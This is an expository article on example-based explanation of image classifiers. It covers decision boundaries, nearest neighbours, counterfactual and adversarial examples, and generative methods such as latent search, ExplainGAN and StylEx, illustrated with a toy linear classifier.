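# Explaining a classifier with generated examples and nearest neighbours

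## Classifiers, decision boundaries and explanation by example

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might sort photographs of dogs by breed, or loan applications into "grant" and "refuse". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their answers with millions of internal numbers. A person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why the network classified a particular photograph as a pug. Explanation by example instead shows people other inputs beside the one in question, each with the class the network gives it, so that they can compare them. These inputs can be real ones from a collection or synthetic ones that a second model generates for the purpose.

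### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and computes a score for every class. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score. If there are only two classes, A and B, a single score is enough. A positive score means A and a negative one means B, and the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which is 50% at a score of 0 and about 98% at a score of 4.

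Consider a toy classifier whose input has only two numbers. The first, x1, measures the shape of an object; the second, x2, measures how bright the background is. The score is

score = x1 + 3·x2 − 4

Suppose someone wants to know why the classifier labelled the input (2, 2) as A. The input being explained is called the query. Four training points, the real examples the classifier learned from, are also available.

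| Point | x1 (shape) | x2 (brightness) | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2 | 2 | 4 | A |
| Training point | 2.3 | 2.2 | 4.9 | A |
| Training point | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | A |
| Training point | 0.8 | 0.7 | −1.1 | B |
| Training point | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.7 | B |

The classes are meant to be two kinds of object, so the classifier should rely on shape and ignore the background. But it gives background brightness (x2) three times the weight of shape (x1). Brightness is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the class in the training data but does not define it. Relying on it does no harm on the training points, because real inputs lie close to the line x1 = x2, where the two measurements rise and fall together. The classifier gets all four points right, so its accuracy does not reveal that it relies on the shortcut.

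### The decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier is tied between two classes. For a network with many classes, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write the boundary between classes i and j as the set of all inputs x with f_i(x) = f_j(x), where f_i and f_j are the two classes' scores. (Where some third class scores higher still, the tie makes no difference to the answer.)

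In the toy case, the boundary is the line x1 + 3·x2 = 4, which is easy to draw by hand. The drawing shows the shortcut, because lowering the query's brightness by 1.33 is enough to reach the line, whereas shape alone would have to fall by 4.

No such drawing exists for an image classifier. Even a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so the boundary is a surface of 3,071 dimensions. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, explain why the methods that work in two dimensions break down. Classifying a point at every position of a grid becomes impossible because the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten values per axis make 100 points for the toy classifier and 10 to the power of 3,072 for the photograph. Flattening the data onto a plane loses most of the information, because two dimensions cannot hold a surface of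 thousands. The usual flattening methods also try to keep all the structure in the data, so they may preserve differences in brightness at the expense of differences between objects. Paiton and colleagues add that points far apart can land on the same spot, and that there is no exact way to get from a spot on the map back to an image.

There are two partial remedies. In the first, Schulz and colleagues flatten the data into a map, using a distance that takes the classifier's probabilities into account. They then lay a grid over the map, turn each grid position back into an approximate image, and colour the position by the class the network gives that image. The resulting map is readable, but it covers only one curved sheet in the space of images.

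Paiton and colleagues instead take a real photograph, pick two directions in which its pixel values can change, and classify points on the flat slice through those directions. The slice doesn't distort distances, but it covers only two directions out of thousands. To explore more, they took 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they searched repeatedly for the direction in which the boundary was nearest, keeping each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. The change needed to reach the boundary became noticeable to the eye only after the fiftieth direction for a normally trained network, and at about the twentieth for a network trained to withstand such changes.

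A network's decision boundary is hard to use as an explanation because the boundary points closest to a photograph tend to look just like the photograph. These points show exactly where the network's classification changes, but a person can learn very little from looking at them.

### Realistic inputs, distance and generators

People can interpret an image when it depicts something. An image made from 3,072 random numbers is coloured noise, and so is almost every point in the space of images. Realistic inputs occupy a small part of the space, called the data manifold. In the toy example, the manifold is the line x1 = x2, and the decision boundary crosses it only once, at (1, 1). The classifier still returns an answer everywhere, including at points far from any real input.

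Much of what follows also depends on which inputs count as close. The simplest measure is straight-line distance. For example, the query (2, 2) is 0.36 from the training point (2.3, 2.2) and 1.77 from (0.8, 0.7). For images, this distance often doesn't match how similar they look. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change most of its pixel values, even though it looks the same to a person.

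An alternative is to measure distance inside the network. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, which is the input's embedding at that layer. Two photographs with the same embedding get the same answer, because the later layers receive only the embedding. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, studies the last hidden layer, just before the scores, where an image classifier has separated the classes and the lists are shortest. He finds that the boundaries are arranged quite differently there than among the pixels. An input's nearest neighbour by embedding may differ from its nearest neighbour by pixels.

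Making new realistic inputs requires a generator, a model trained to produce them. It starts from a code, a list of numbers usually much shorter than the image, and the space of all codes is its latent space. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) describes three families of generator. A variational autoencoder has one part that compresses an image into a code and another that turns codes back into images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a code of random noise into an image, sometimes with an existing image as an additional input. A diffusion model adds noise to an image and then removes it over many steps, and one can steer the removal towards a chosen class.

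Small changes to a code usually change the picture gradually, so a person can adjust the code in steps and watch the picture change. For the toy data, a perfect generator would need one number t as its code and would produce the point (t, t). Setting t = 2 gives the query, and lowering t moves the point along the manifold until it reaches the boundary at t = 1. *Linking in Style* (2024) does something similar with a real classifier of dogs. It shifts the network's internal representation of a photograph step by step towards another breed and uses a generator to show each step as an image. From Pug to Chihuahua, the area of the ears grows continuously, while the brightness levels off once the image has crossed the boundary. From Border Collie to Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body grow lighter around the crossing. A person can see these changes and ask whether the classifier should be using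 ears and fur colour to tell these dogs apart.

### Kinds of example

Examples used as explanations can be sorted by three criteria: whether there is a query, which side of the decision boundary the example lies on and how near it is to the boundary, and whether the example is real or synthetic. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, sort real examples in much the same way, by their relation to the query and the boundary. The table applies all three criteria to the toy classifier, with one case of each kind.

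| Query? | Where the example lies | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Same side, close to the query | Similar example: (2.3, 2.2), score 4.9 | Variation of the query: (2.1, 2.1), score 4.4 |
| Yes | Same side, towards the boundary | Semi-factual: (1.3, 1.4), score 1.5 | Semi-factual: (1.1, 1.1), score 0.4 |
| Yes | Other side | Nearest unlike neighbour: (0.8, 0.7), score −1.1 | Counterfactual: (0.9, 0.9), score −0.4 |
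| No | Far from the boundary | Prototype of A: (2.3, 2.2), score 4.9 | Prototype of A: (3, 3), score 8 |
| No | On the boundary or close to it | A real input with nearly tied scores (the toy data have none) | Boundary sample: (1, 1), score 0 |

A similar example shows what the network treats as alike, which is especially useful for explaining mistakes. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a network that read a handwritten 6 as a 1. The nearest training image was a 1, which suggests where the error came from. A semi-factual shows that the classifier would have given the same answer even if the input had been as different as the example. A counterfactual is an input close to the query that the classifier puts in another class. Its real-data counterpart is the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest real example from another class. Together, a semi-factual and a counterfactual bracket the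 decision boundary, although Poché and colleagues warn that the line between them may cross it several times.

A prototype is typical of a class according to the classifier, and a boundary sample is a realistic input on or near the boundary. Neither requires a query, so both provide information about the classifier in general. The same point can be more than one kind of example. For instance, (2.3, 2.2) is a similar example when explaining the query and a prototype when explaining class A.

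Researchers disagree about whether to use real or synthetic examples. Poché and colleagues prefer real ones. A real example is plausible by definition, and the user doesn't need a second model to explain the first. But the choice is limited to the examples in the collection, and in a space of thousands of dimensions these lie far apart. The closest one in another class may differ from the query in dozens of ways, and the user cannot tell which difference affected the classification. A generator can produce an example that is much closer to the query and changes much less of it, but the user then has to trust the generator.

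Plausible examples can also mislead, as the toy classifier shows. Between the query (2, 2) and the real point (0.8, 0.7), shape and brightness drop by roughly the same amount, so a viewer who expects classifiers of objects to rely on shape will take the example as confirmation. The generated point (0.9, 0.9) misleads in the same way. Both examples are realistic, but neither shows that brightness accounts for about three quarters of the drop in score. The point (2, 0.5) would reveal the influence of brightness, because shape is unchanged and the score falls to −0.5, which means B. But this point lies well off the manifold, and a generator that has learned the data accurately will avoid it. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects how the classifier behaves. Faithfulness is separate from realism, which concerns the data, and methods that aim for both may have to trade some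 of one for the other.

### Precedents and counterfactuals

Two lines of research led to these examples, and they were largely separate for a long time. The older is case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by finding a similar past one and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, illustrate it with a physician who is reminded of a patient from two weeks before and uses that patient's diagnosis and treatment as a guide. They trace the idea to Roger Schank's work on memory in the early 1980s. The first such system was Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Edwina Rissland's group, which included legal scholars, then built HYPO, a program that used precedents to produce and assess arguments for both sides of a case.

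From the start, people also used precedents to persuade. In *CBR in Context*, Leake (1996) gives the example of a tax lawyer who claims a home-office deduction for a client. The lawyer points to similar cases in which the authorities allowed the deduction, and argues that these are more relevant than the cases in which they did not. Leake thought case-based systems had an advantage over neural networks because they could show users the actual cases behind a conclusion, while neural networks provided no explanation.

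The next step was to explain a network's predictions by retrieving similar cases. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, used a trained model to measure distance, so the training cases they retrieved were those most similar to the query according to the model. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, recount that the network predicted deaths from pneumonia and that Caruana's group compared patients by their embeddings. In the same period, a group in South Korea used a network to make the prediction and a case-based system to retrieve neighbours that explained it. In the mid-2000s, a group in Dublin noticed that the nearest case may not be the most convincing. A case nearer to the decision boundary that gets the same answer is a stronger argument, because the query is farther from the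 boundary and the answer should hold for it even more clearly. Keane and Kenny's survey of 1,102 search results found 21 distinct systems that pair a network with case retrieval for explanation. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had properly tested whether the cases helped people.

The other line of work began with a legal question. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) asked what a person is owed when a machine turns down their application. They argued that European data protection law contains no binding right to an explanation, and that an account of millions of internal variables would be of little use to a layperson. They proposed telling the person what would have changed the decision. For example, a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 could tell them that it would have lent to them if they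 earned £45,000. The applicant can understand this, can contest it if the income figure is wrong, and knows what to aim for, while the bank need not disclose how its model works. Wachter and colleagues borrowed the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophy, especially David Lewis's work, to require that the alternative differ from the facts as little as possible. They also acknowledged that several nearby alternatives may help more than the single nearest.

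They were careful to note that a counterfactual describes the belief behind a decision, and that the belief can be nonsense. If someone trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn, it is correct that they would not have trusted a Leo. Similarly, if a darker background would have changed a classifier's answer, that is a fact about the classifier, not about the object in the picture.

A change to a named variable, such as £15,000 more income, is easy to understand, but a single pixel has no such meaning, and the smallest change to the pixels that alters a network's answer is likely to be invisible. Kirilenko and colleagues say this is why methods that worked on tables of named variables were difficult to apply to images, and why researchers turned to generators to adapt them.

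## Counterfactual examples and how they differ from adversarial examples

A counterfactual is the solution to a minimisation problem. Write f(x) for the class that the classifier gives the query x, and d for a measure of distance. The counterfactual is the input x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

A counterfactual example for an input x is the closest input x′ that gets a different answer from the classifier f. Someone whose loan application failed wants a particular answer, so her counterfactual must satisfy f(x′) = "grant".

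A condition that either holds or fails is awkward for a computer search, because a near miss gives no hint of which way to go. Wachter and colleagues therefore turned the condition into a penalty. They minimise

λ · (score of x′ − target score)² + d(x, x′)

and increase the weight λ until the score is close enough to the target. Software that trains networks can also do this. In training, the inputs stay fixed and the network's weights change, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

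*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) points out that a counterfactual example only has to pass the classifier's threshold, typically a probability of 50%. A penalty that keeps pulling the probability towards 100% leads to needlessly large changes to the input, so the paper uses one that drops to zero a little beyond the threshold.

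### The solution for a linear score

If the score is linear, nobody needs to search. Let the score be s(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, and let d be straight-line distance. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to w, so the shortest route to the boundary runs that way:

x′ = x − (s(x) / ‖w‖²) · w, at distance |s(x)| / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The toy classifier has w = (1, 3), so ‖w‖² = 10. The query (2, 2) has a score of 4, so the formula subtracts 0.4 · (1, 3) from it, which gives (1.6, 0.8), a point 1.26 from the query. The classifier is tied at that point, and the slightest further step in the same direction gives class B.

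Brightness falls three times as far as shape, which is the ratio of their weights, so this point shows the shortcut. But the proportions depend on the choice of distance, as the other two common choices show.

| Distance to minimise | Closest boundary point | Change in shape | Change in brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (1.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Sum of the changes | (2, 0.67) | 0 | −1.33 |
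| Largest single change | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |

Minimising the sum of the changes puts the whole change into the feature with the most influence, whereas minimising the largest change spreads it evenly across the features. The evenly changed input lands on the line of realistic inputs only because that line happens to run in the same direction as the change.

Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, they looked for the smallest change that would bring the prediction to the average. When they measured the change by straight-line distance and restricted race to its two permitted values, the answers included a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. They then divided each variable's change by how much that variable typically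 varies, and minimised the sum. With this measure, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed. For both black students in the sample, the answer also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

### Requiring a realistic result

A grade average of −1.6 solves the minimisation but describes no possible student. The remedy is a second condition, which Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write as membership of the data manifold M:

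minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ in M

In the toy example, M is the data line, which meets the boundary only at (1, 1), so that point is the answer under any measure of distance. Its straight-line distance from the query is 1.41, compared with 1.26 for the unconstrained answer. Adding a constraint cannot reduce the minimum distance.

When the manifold is flat, as it is here, the closed form still works if we replace w with its component along the manifold. The weights (1, 3) are the sum of (2, 2), which points along the data line, and (−1, 1), which is perpendicular to it. Using (2, 2) in the formula gives a step of (4/8) · (2, 2) = (1, 1), which moves the query to the point (1, 1).

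The condition also has a drawback, because the part it discards, (−1, 1), is the only evidence that brightness counts for more than shape. A classifier with the score 4·x1 − 4 ignores the background, yet it gives every point on the data line the same score as the toy classifier does, so its counterfactual for the query is also (1, 1). Someone who sees only realistic counterfactuals cannot tell the two classifiers apart.

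### The same problem in research on attacks

Earlier work had used the same minimisation without the manifold condition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network give it a chosen label, while keeping the pixel values within their normal range. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of photographs, the network classified all the originals correctly but labelled every altered version "ostrich".

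Wachter and colleagues acknowledged the overlap when they proposed counterfactual explanations, calling the smallest change that alters an image's class "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent. They also derived upper limits on the distance between the two kinds of solution and checked these limits on several real datasets.

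A loan applicant can read her counterfactual, but the smallest change that alters a photograph's classification is usually invisible, largely because a photograph has so many input values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528. Suppose a linear score gives each value a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, and the photograph's score is 1. According to the closed form, the smallest change that brings the score to 0 moves every value by about 0.0066 on a scale from 0 to 1, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move lowers the score by only 0.0000066, but together the 150,528 moves lower it by 1. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so each value changes by less than two levels.

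The straight-line distance between the altered photograph and the original is 2.6. According to the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, two different photographs of this size are typically about 130 apart.

The direction of the change matters far more than its size. If the same 150,528 moves had random signs, most would cancel out and the score would typically shift by less than 0.003. Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

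Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule for linear scores. If each of n values moves by ε in the most harmful direction, and the weights have an average size of m, the score changes by ε·m·n. When n is large, tiny changes to each pixel can therefore add up to a large change in the score. They argued that the rule carries over to real networks, which are not linear but behave linearly enough because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image network, by changing each pixel by no more than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record.

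Measured distortions have the right order of magnitude. Szegedy and colleagues found an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 photographs for AlexNet, another image network. This is close to 0.0066 only by luck, because the weights of ±0.001 are invented. For digits of only 784 pixels, the smallest sufficient distortions averaged between 0.058 and 0.14, depending on the model, which is consistent with the idea that each pixel must change more when there are fewer of them. Researchers still dispute whether linearity is the real cause. Some have argued that the class boundaries lie close to the manifold, at a tilt to it, and others that networks use patterns which predict the class well but which people don't notice.

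### Proposed ways to tell them apart

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial examples fail as explanations. Researchers studying attacks used distance measures that favour many small changes over a few readable ones. The resulting images also lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both. They counter the first with work in which changing a single pixel often made a network misclassify an image. Such a change is visible and as sparse as possible, but it explains nothing. They counter the second by noting that adversarial images still fooled networks after being printed and photographed with cheap cameras. These images exist in the actual world, so they can hardly be impossible.

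They attribute the difference to meaning. The computation is the same in both cases, but income means something to an applicant and the redness of one pixel does not. They suggest that image counterfactuals would become explanations if researchers could find meaningful quantities inside the network. In their hypothetical example, a network labels a photograph "building" but would have labelled it "car" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They concede that neurons with such a clear meaning appear to be the exception, since some respond to cats, foxes and cars alike.

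In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) distinguishes the two by whether the classifier must be wrong. Both are inputs close to the query that the classifier labels differently from it, but an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. He illustrates this with a hypothetical classifier that never makes mistakes. It has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, because for any image of a 3 there is a closest image that it classifies as something else, perhaps a 9 that resembles the 3. Even so, the same search often finds both.

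He also gives a case that counts against Browne and Swift. A bank's online loan application asks about salary, open loans and pets, among other things. An applicant learns that she would get the loan if she earned €5,000 more and had one fewer open loan, which is a counterfactual explanation. She could also get it by claiming two more pets than she has. The number of pets is as easy to understand as a salary, but claiming extra pets is an attack because it changes the decision without changing her ability to repay.

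Freiesleben explains why, for photographs, the closest input that a network classifies differently is usually misclassified. Training images of different classes lie far apart, and most inputs between them are unlike any the network was trained on. A search that starts at one photograph and stops at the first change of class will probably stop among these inputs, where the network's classifications are unreliable.

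A third proposal goes back to the idea of a possible world and makes it measurable. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, define both kinds of example by three properties. Both must be close to the query, and the classifier must put both in the target class. The third property is the example's likelihood under the distribution that produced the data, which must be above a threshold for a counterfactual and below it for an adversarial example. Nobody knows that distribution for photographs, so in practice a generator has to stand in for it. They estimate an example's realism by how many more bits than the query it would take up in a compressed file, if the compression were tuned to the generator. An adversarial example should take up many more. (They call this property "fidelity", a word that Bender and colleagues use for faithfulness to the classifier.)

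Vaeth and colleagues also introduce affirmative examples, which are counterfactuals of counterfactuals. The search starts from the counterfactual and looks for a close, realistic input that the classifier puts back in the original class. From the toy counterfactual (0.9, 0.9), one affirmative example is (1.1, 1.1), with a score of 0.4. An affirmative example doesn't have to be near the query. Affirmative examples let viewers check their reading of the counterfactual. Someone who thinks a dog became a Chihuahua because its ears grew can see whether the ears shrink again when the classifier's answer changes back.

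### Hard cases

All three proposals agree about ordinary adversarial noise in photographs. They diverge in less typical cases.

**Errors on the manifold.** *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues with two classes of points in a high-dimensional space, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. A network trained on a million points made no errors on ten million more, but its boundary was an ellipsoid that cut through the spheres in places, so it assigned some points on one sphere to the other. Such a point is as realistic as any other in the data, so it is a counterfactual if the test is likelihood. It is adversarial by Freiesleben's definition, because its radius settles its true class and the network gets that class wrong. The true class is the better test here, because the error comes from a local flaw in the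 boundary and would mislead a viewer who took it as typical of the network. Bender and colleagues likewise argue that, in methods for photographs, keeping the search on the manifold does not prevent adversarial results, because classifiers have accidental local variations there too.

**Realistic images with no clear class.** Some digits fall between a 4 and a 9, and careful readers would disagree about which they are. Such cases aren't rare, because the closest realistic input across the boundary of an accurate classifier is likely to be ambiguous. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true class, and by his definition such inputs cannot be adversarial. A test based on likelihood depends on a threshold that the user chooses, since people do write digits like these, though less often than clear ones. Browne and Swift's criterion is also hard to apply, because the individual pixels mean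 nothing, but anyone can see that the top of the 4 has closed into a loop.

An experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, described in the same essay, makes it less clear what an image's true class is. They trained networks to withstand small changes to images, then searched for changes that would still alter the networks' answers. These changes moved an image a straight-line distance of at most 30, while two photographs are typically 130 apart. People who saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their judgements, but random changes of the same size had no effect on them. The images are not adversarial if the true class is what people see, because that changed along with the networks' answers. If the true class is instead the object photographed, the images fooled both the networks and the people.

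**Shortcuts.** The toy point (2, 0.5) has the query's shape and a darker background, and the classifier puts it in class B. Suppose the true members of class A are the objects with a shape value above 1, which fits all the training points. Then the classifier is wrong about this point, so it is adversarial by Freiesleben's definition. It is also adversarial by the likelihood criterion, because it lies off the data line. But it is the most useful point in the example for someone checking the classifier, because it isolates the effect of the background. It is unrealistic only in that the data happened to contain no such object. Browne and Swift handle this case best. Both features have a meaning, and they hold that a counterfactual which names an improper factor, such as race in a hiring decision, still explains the decision, even if it only gives a reason to disregard that decision.

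The shortcut case suggests that an adversarial example can also be explanatory. Whether an input is adversarial depends on its true class, which Freiesleben's definition captures well wherever a true class exists. An input is explanatory if a person can see what changed and the classifier responds to that change in general. A misclassified input can meet both conditions, and developers hope to find such mistakes. Filtering examples by likelihood is a practical way to exclude invisible noise, but it also removes evidence of shortcuts.

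### Whether the smallest change is the best one

Freiesleben holds that a counterfactual must be the closest input that changes the decision, while an attacker can use any input that is close enough. He argues that a more distant counterfactual may include changes that make no difference. For example, a bank that rejected a woman's application might accept either of two altered versions, identical except that the more distant one also changes her gender to male. If she sees only the more distant version, she will conclude that her gender counted against her, although it had no influence on the decision.

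Bender and colleagues agree that a distant example mixes relevant and irrelevant features, but they object to making the change as small as possible. If a classifier places a portrait right on the border between "smiling" and "serious", faint changes to almost any mix of unrelated pixels will flip the label, and a viewer learns nothing from them. Bender and colleagues would rather make a clear change to the mouth alone, even though it is larger.

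The disagreement depends partly on the choice of distance. In the toy example, lowering brightness alone takes only a slightly longer step than the mixed change, and it is the shortest step when d is the sum of the changes. So a suitable distance can make a single-feature change the closest one. Closeness still matters, because lowering shape alone would also change the class, but only after a much longer step, and would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies mainly on shape. For photographs, summing the changes over pixels doesn't help, as the one-pixel attacks show. The distance would have to measure changes in features such as mouths and hair.

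But when the query already lies next to the boundary, no choice of distance makes a change visible, so the example has to go well past the boundary. On the toy data line, the classifier reaches a probability of 98% for class B at (0, 0), which is twice as far from the query as (1, 1). Mothilal and colleagues advise against such overshooting because they have loan applicants in mind, for whom every additional change is a burden. Extra changes don't burden someone who wants to see what a classifier responds to in a photograph, so for that purpose Bender and colleagues have the stronger case.

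## How generative models produce counterfactuals

A program can use a generator as an approximation of the data manifold and search for the counterfactual among the images the generator can make. Researchers have done this in four ways, which differ in what the program changes to turn the query into the counterfactual and in what it needs from the classifier.

Most of these methods need the classifier's gradient. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each input value, so it points in the direction where a small step changes the score most. For the toy classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, (1, 3), at every point. For a neural network, it differs from image to image, and computing it requires the network's internal weights, so someone who can only submit images and read the answers cannot compute it.

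| What the program changes | What it needs from the classifier | Which generator it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The query's code in latent space | Gradients at every step | One for the kind of image, usable with any classifier |
| Single coordinates of the generator's style | Gradients while the generator trains, then only scores | A new one for each classifier |
| The query's pixels, with a diffusion model to keep them realistic | Gradients at every step | One for the kind of image, usable with any classifier |
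| The query's embedding in a large pretrained network | Only scores | One for the pretrained network and the kind of image |

### Searching the latent space

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, trained a generator G on unlabelled images, together with an encoder that finds the code for a given image. To explain a query x, they encode it as z and then move z in small steps. After each step they decode z into an image, run the classifier on that image and use the gradient to choose the next step. The search minimises

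L(x, G(z)) + λ · ℓ(f(G(z)), target class)

Here L measures how far the decoded image is from the query, and ℓ is the classifier's training loss, which is large when the classifier gives the target class a low probability. This is the penalty of Wachter and colleagues, except that the search changes the code, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. The search stops when the classifier's prediction switches to the target class, and the image decoded at that point is the counterfactual.

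In the toy example, the search starts from the query's code, t = 2. Let L be the squared straight-line distance and ℓ be the negative log-probability of class B. With λ = 3 and steps of 0.05 times the gradient, the code moves from 2 to 1.41, then to 1.03 and then to 0.91. The score there is −0.4, so the classifier predicts B and the search returns the point (0.91, 0.91). If the weight λ is below 2, the search never crosses the boundary, because the pull back towards the query becomes too strong first. At λ = 1, it settles near t = 1.26, where the classifier still predicts A.

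The intermediate images can be as informative as the final one. When Joshi and colleagues turned a handwritten 5 into a 7, the classifier's prediction changed from 5 to 8 and then to 7, even though the intermediate digits already looked like 7s to a person. A small smudge on a 1 was enough to make the same classifier label it an 8.

They also used the method to check whether a hair-colour classifier relied on gender as a shortcut. They trained two networks to tell black hair from blond in photographs of celebrities. One learned from all the black-haired and blond faces, and the other from only black-haired men and blond women. A third network then classified the gender of the face in each photograph and in its counterfactual. The apparent gender changed in 17% of cases for the first hair-colour network and in 43% for the second. Among blond women, the figures were 5% and 50%.

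The results for black-haired men are harder to interpret. Their apparent gender changed in 77% of cases for the network with the built-in shortcut, but also in 46% for the network without it. That network may have learned a weaker version of the same shortcut from the full collection. The generator could also be responsible. If most of the blond people in its training data were women, the realistic blond image nearest to a dark-haired man may show a woman. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Joshi and colleagues list the method's reliance on the generator as a stand-in for the manifold among its limitations.

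The search can also fail to reach the target class. It relies on a gradient that passes through both the classifier and the generator, and either can shrink it until it is too close to zero to be useful. In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain that the problem is worse with many classes, because the target may be far away and the path then leads through the regions of other classes. In their test on handwritten digits, about 17% of the counterfactuals found by latent search did not reach the target class. They also criticise the counterfactuals that do reach it, because a search that stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes returns an image just across the classifier's boundary. A counterfactual that the classifier calls a 6 may therefore lack the features of a real 6.

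### Training the generator with the classifier

A generator trained without the classifier may leave out the details the classifier relies on. Signs of disease take up a tiny part of a retinal photograph, so a generator can produce convincing retinas without learning to reproduce those signs. Searching its latent space then cannot turn an image of a healthy retina into one of a diseased retina.

*ExplainGAN* (Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) builds a generator for one particular classifier. In a single pass, the network takes a query image and produces a version of it from the other class, along with a mask that marks the changed pixels. The final image uses the generated version inside the mask and the original outside it. The training loss grows if the classifier fails to put this combined image in the other class. It also grows if the mask is large or scattered, so the network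 learns to make compact changes that a person can find.

ExplainGAN transformed ultrasound images of the heart to explain a classifier that distinguishes two-chamber from four-chamber views. It mainly changed the right ventricle and the shape of the pericardium, the sac around the heart, but not the right atrium. However, it handled only two classes at a time and produced one transformed image per query, with all the changes made together.

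*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced *StylEx*, a method that separates the changes that make up a counterfactual. It builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN in which a long list of numbers, called style coordinates, controls how the image looks. Earlier work had found that many of these coordinates each control a single visible property, such as hair colour. *StylEx* trains such a generator so that some coordinates control the properties the classifier responds to.

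An encoder turns a training image x into a code. The generator receives this code together with the classifier's output for x, and tries to produce an image x′ that matches x. The training minimises the sum of four losses:

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

- L_adv comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. It makes the generator's images realistic.
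- L_reg is StyleGAN2's usual regulariser, which keeps the image from changing abruptly when the code changes a little.
- L_rec measures how much x′ differs from x in its pixels, in a perceptual comparison by another network, and in the code that the encoder assigns to it.
- L_cls measures how much the classifier's probabilities for x′ differ from those for x. It is zero when they agree.

The last term, L_cls, brings in the classifier. If the generator reconstructs a diseased retina without the signs of disease, the pixels barely change but the classifier's output does, so L_cls is large and the generator has to learn to draw those signs.

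After training, a search called AttFind looks for the coordinates that matter. To find what makes the classifier answer "dog", for instance, it starts from a set of images that the classifier does not call dogs and proceeds as follows:

1. For every image, change each style coordinate up and down, one at a time, and record how much the classifier's score for "dog" rises.
2. Average the effect of each coordinate over the images. Discard any coordinate that raises the score in both directions.
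3. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
4. Set aside the images in which this one change had a large effect, and repeat with the rest until no images remain or the list is long enough.

The search needs only the classifier's scores, because it tries every coordinate instead of following a gradient. To explain a single photograph, one can rank the coordinates by their effect on its score and show the strongest. If no single coordinate is strong enough to change the classifier's prediction, a second procedure adds coordinates one at a time, choosing the one that helps most at each step, until the prediction changes.

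*Explaining in Style* measured how often changing at most ten coordinates flipped the classifier's answer, using 1,000 random images per classifier. It repeated the test with a generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Flipped, generator trained with the classifier | Flipped, generator trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
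| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Healthy or diseased retinas | 100% | 0% |

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces, since glasses and hair are so prominent that any good generator learns them. It mattered for retinas, where a generator trained without the classifier produced only images that were classified as healthy. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates was not enough, and it took 40 to flip the classification of 94% of the images.

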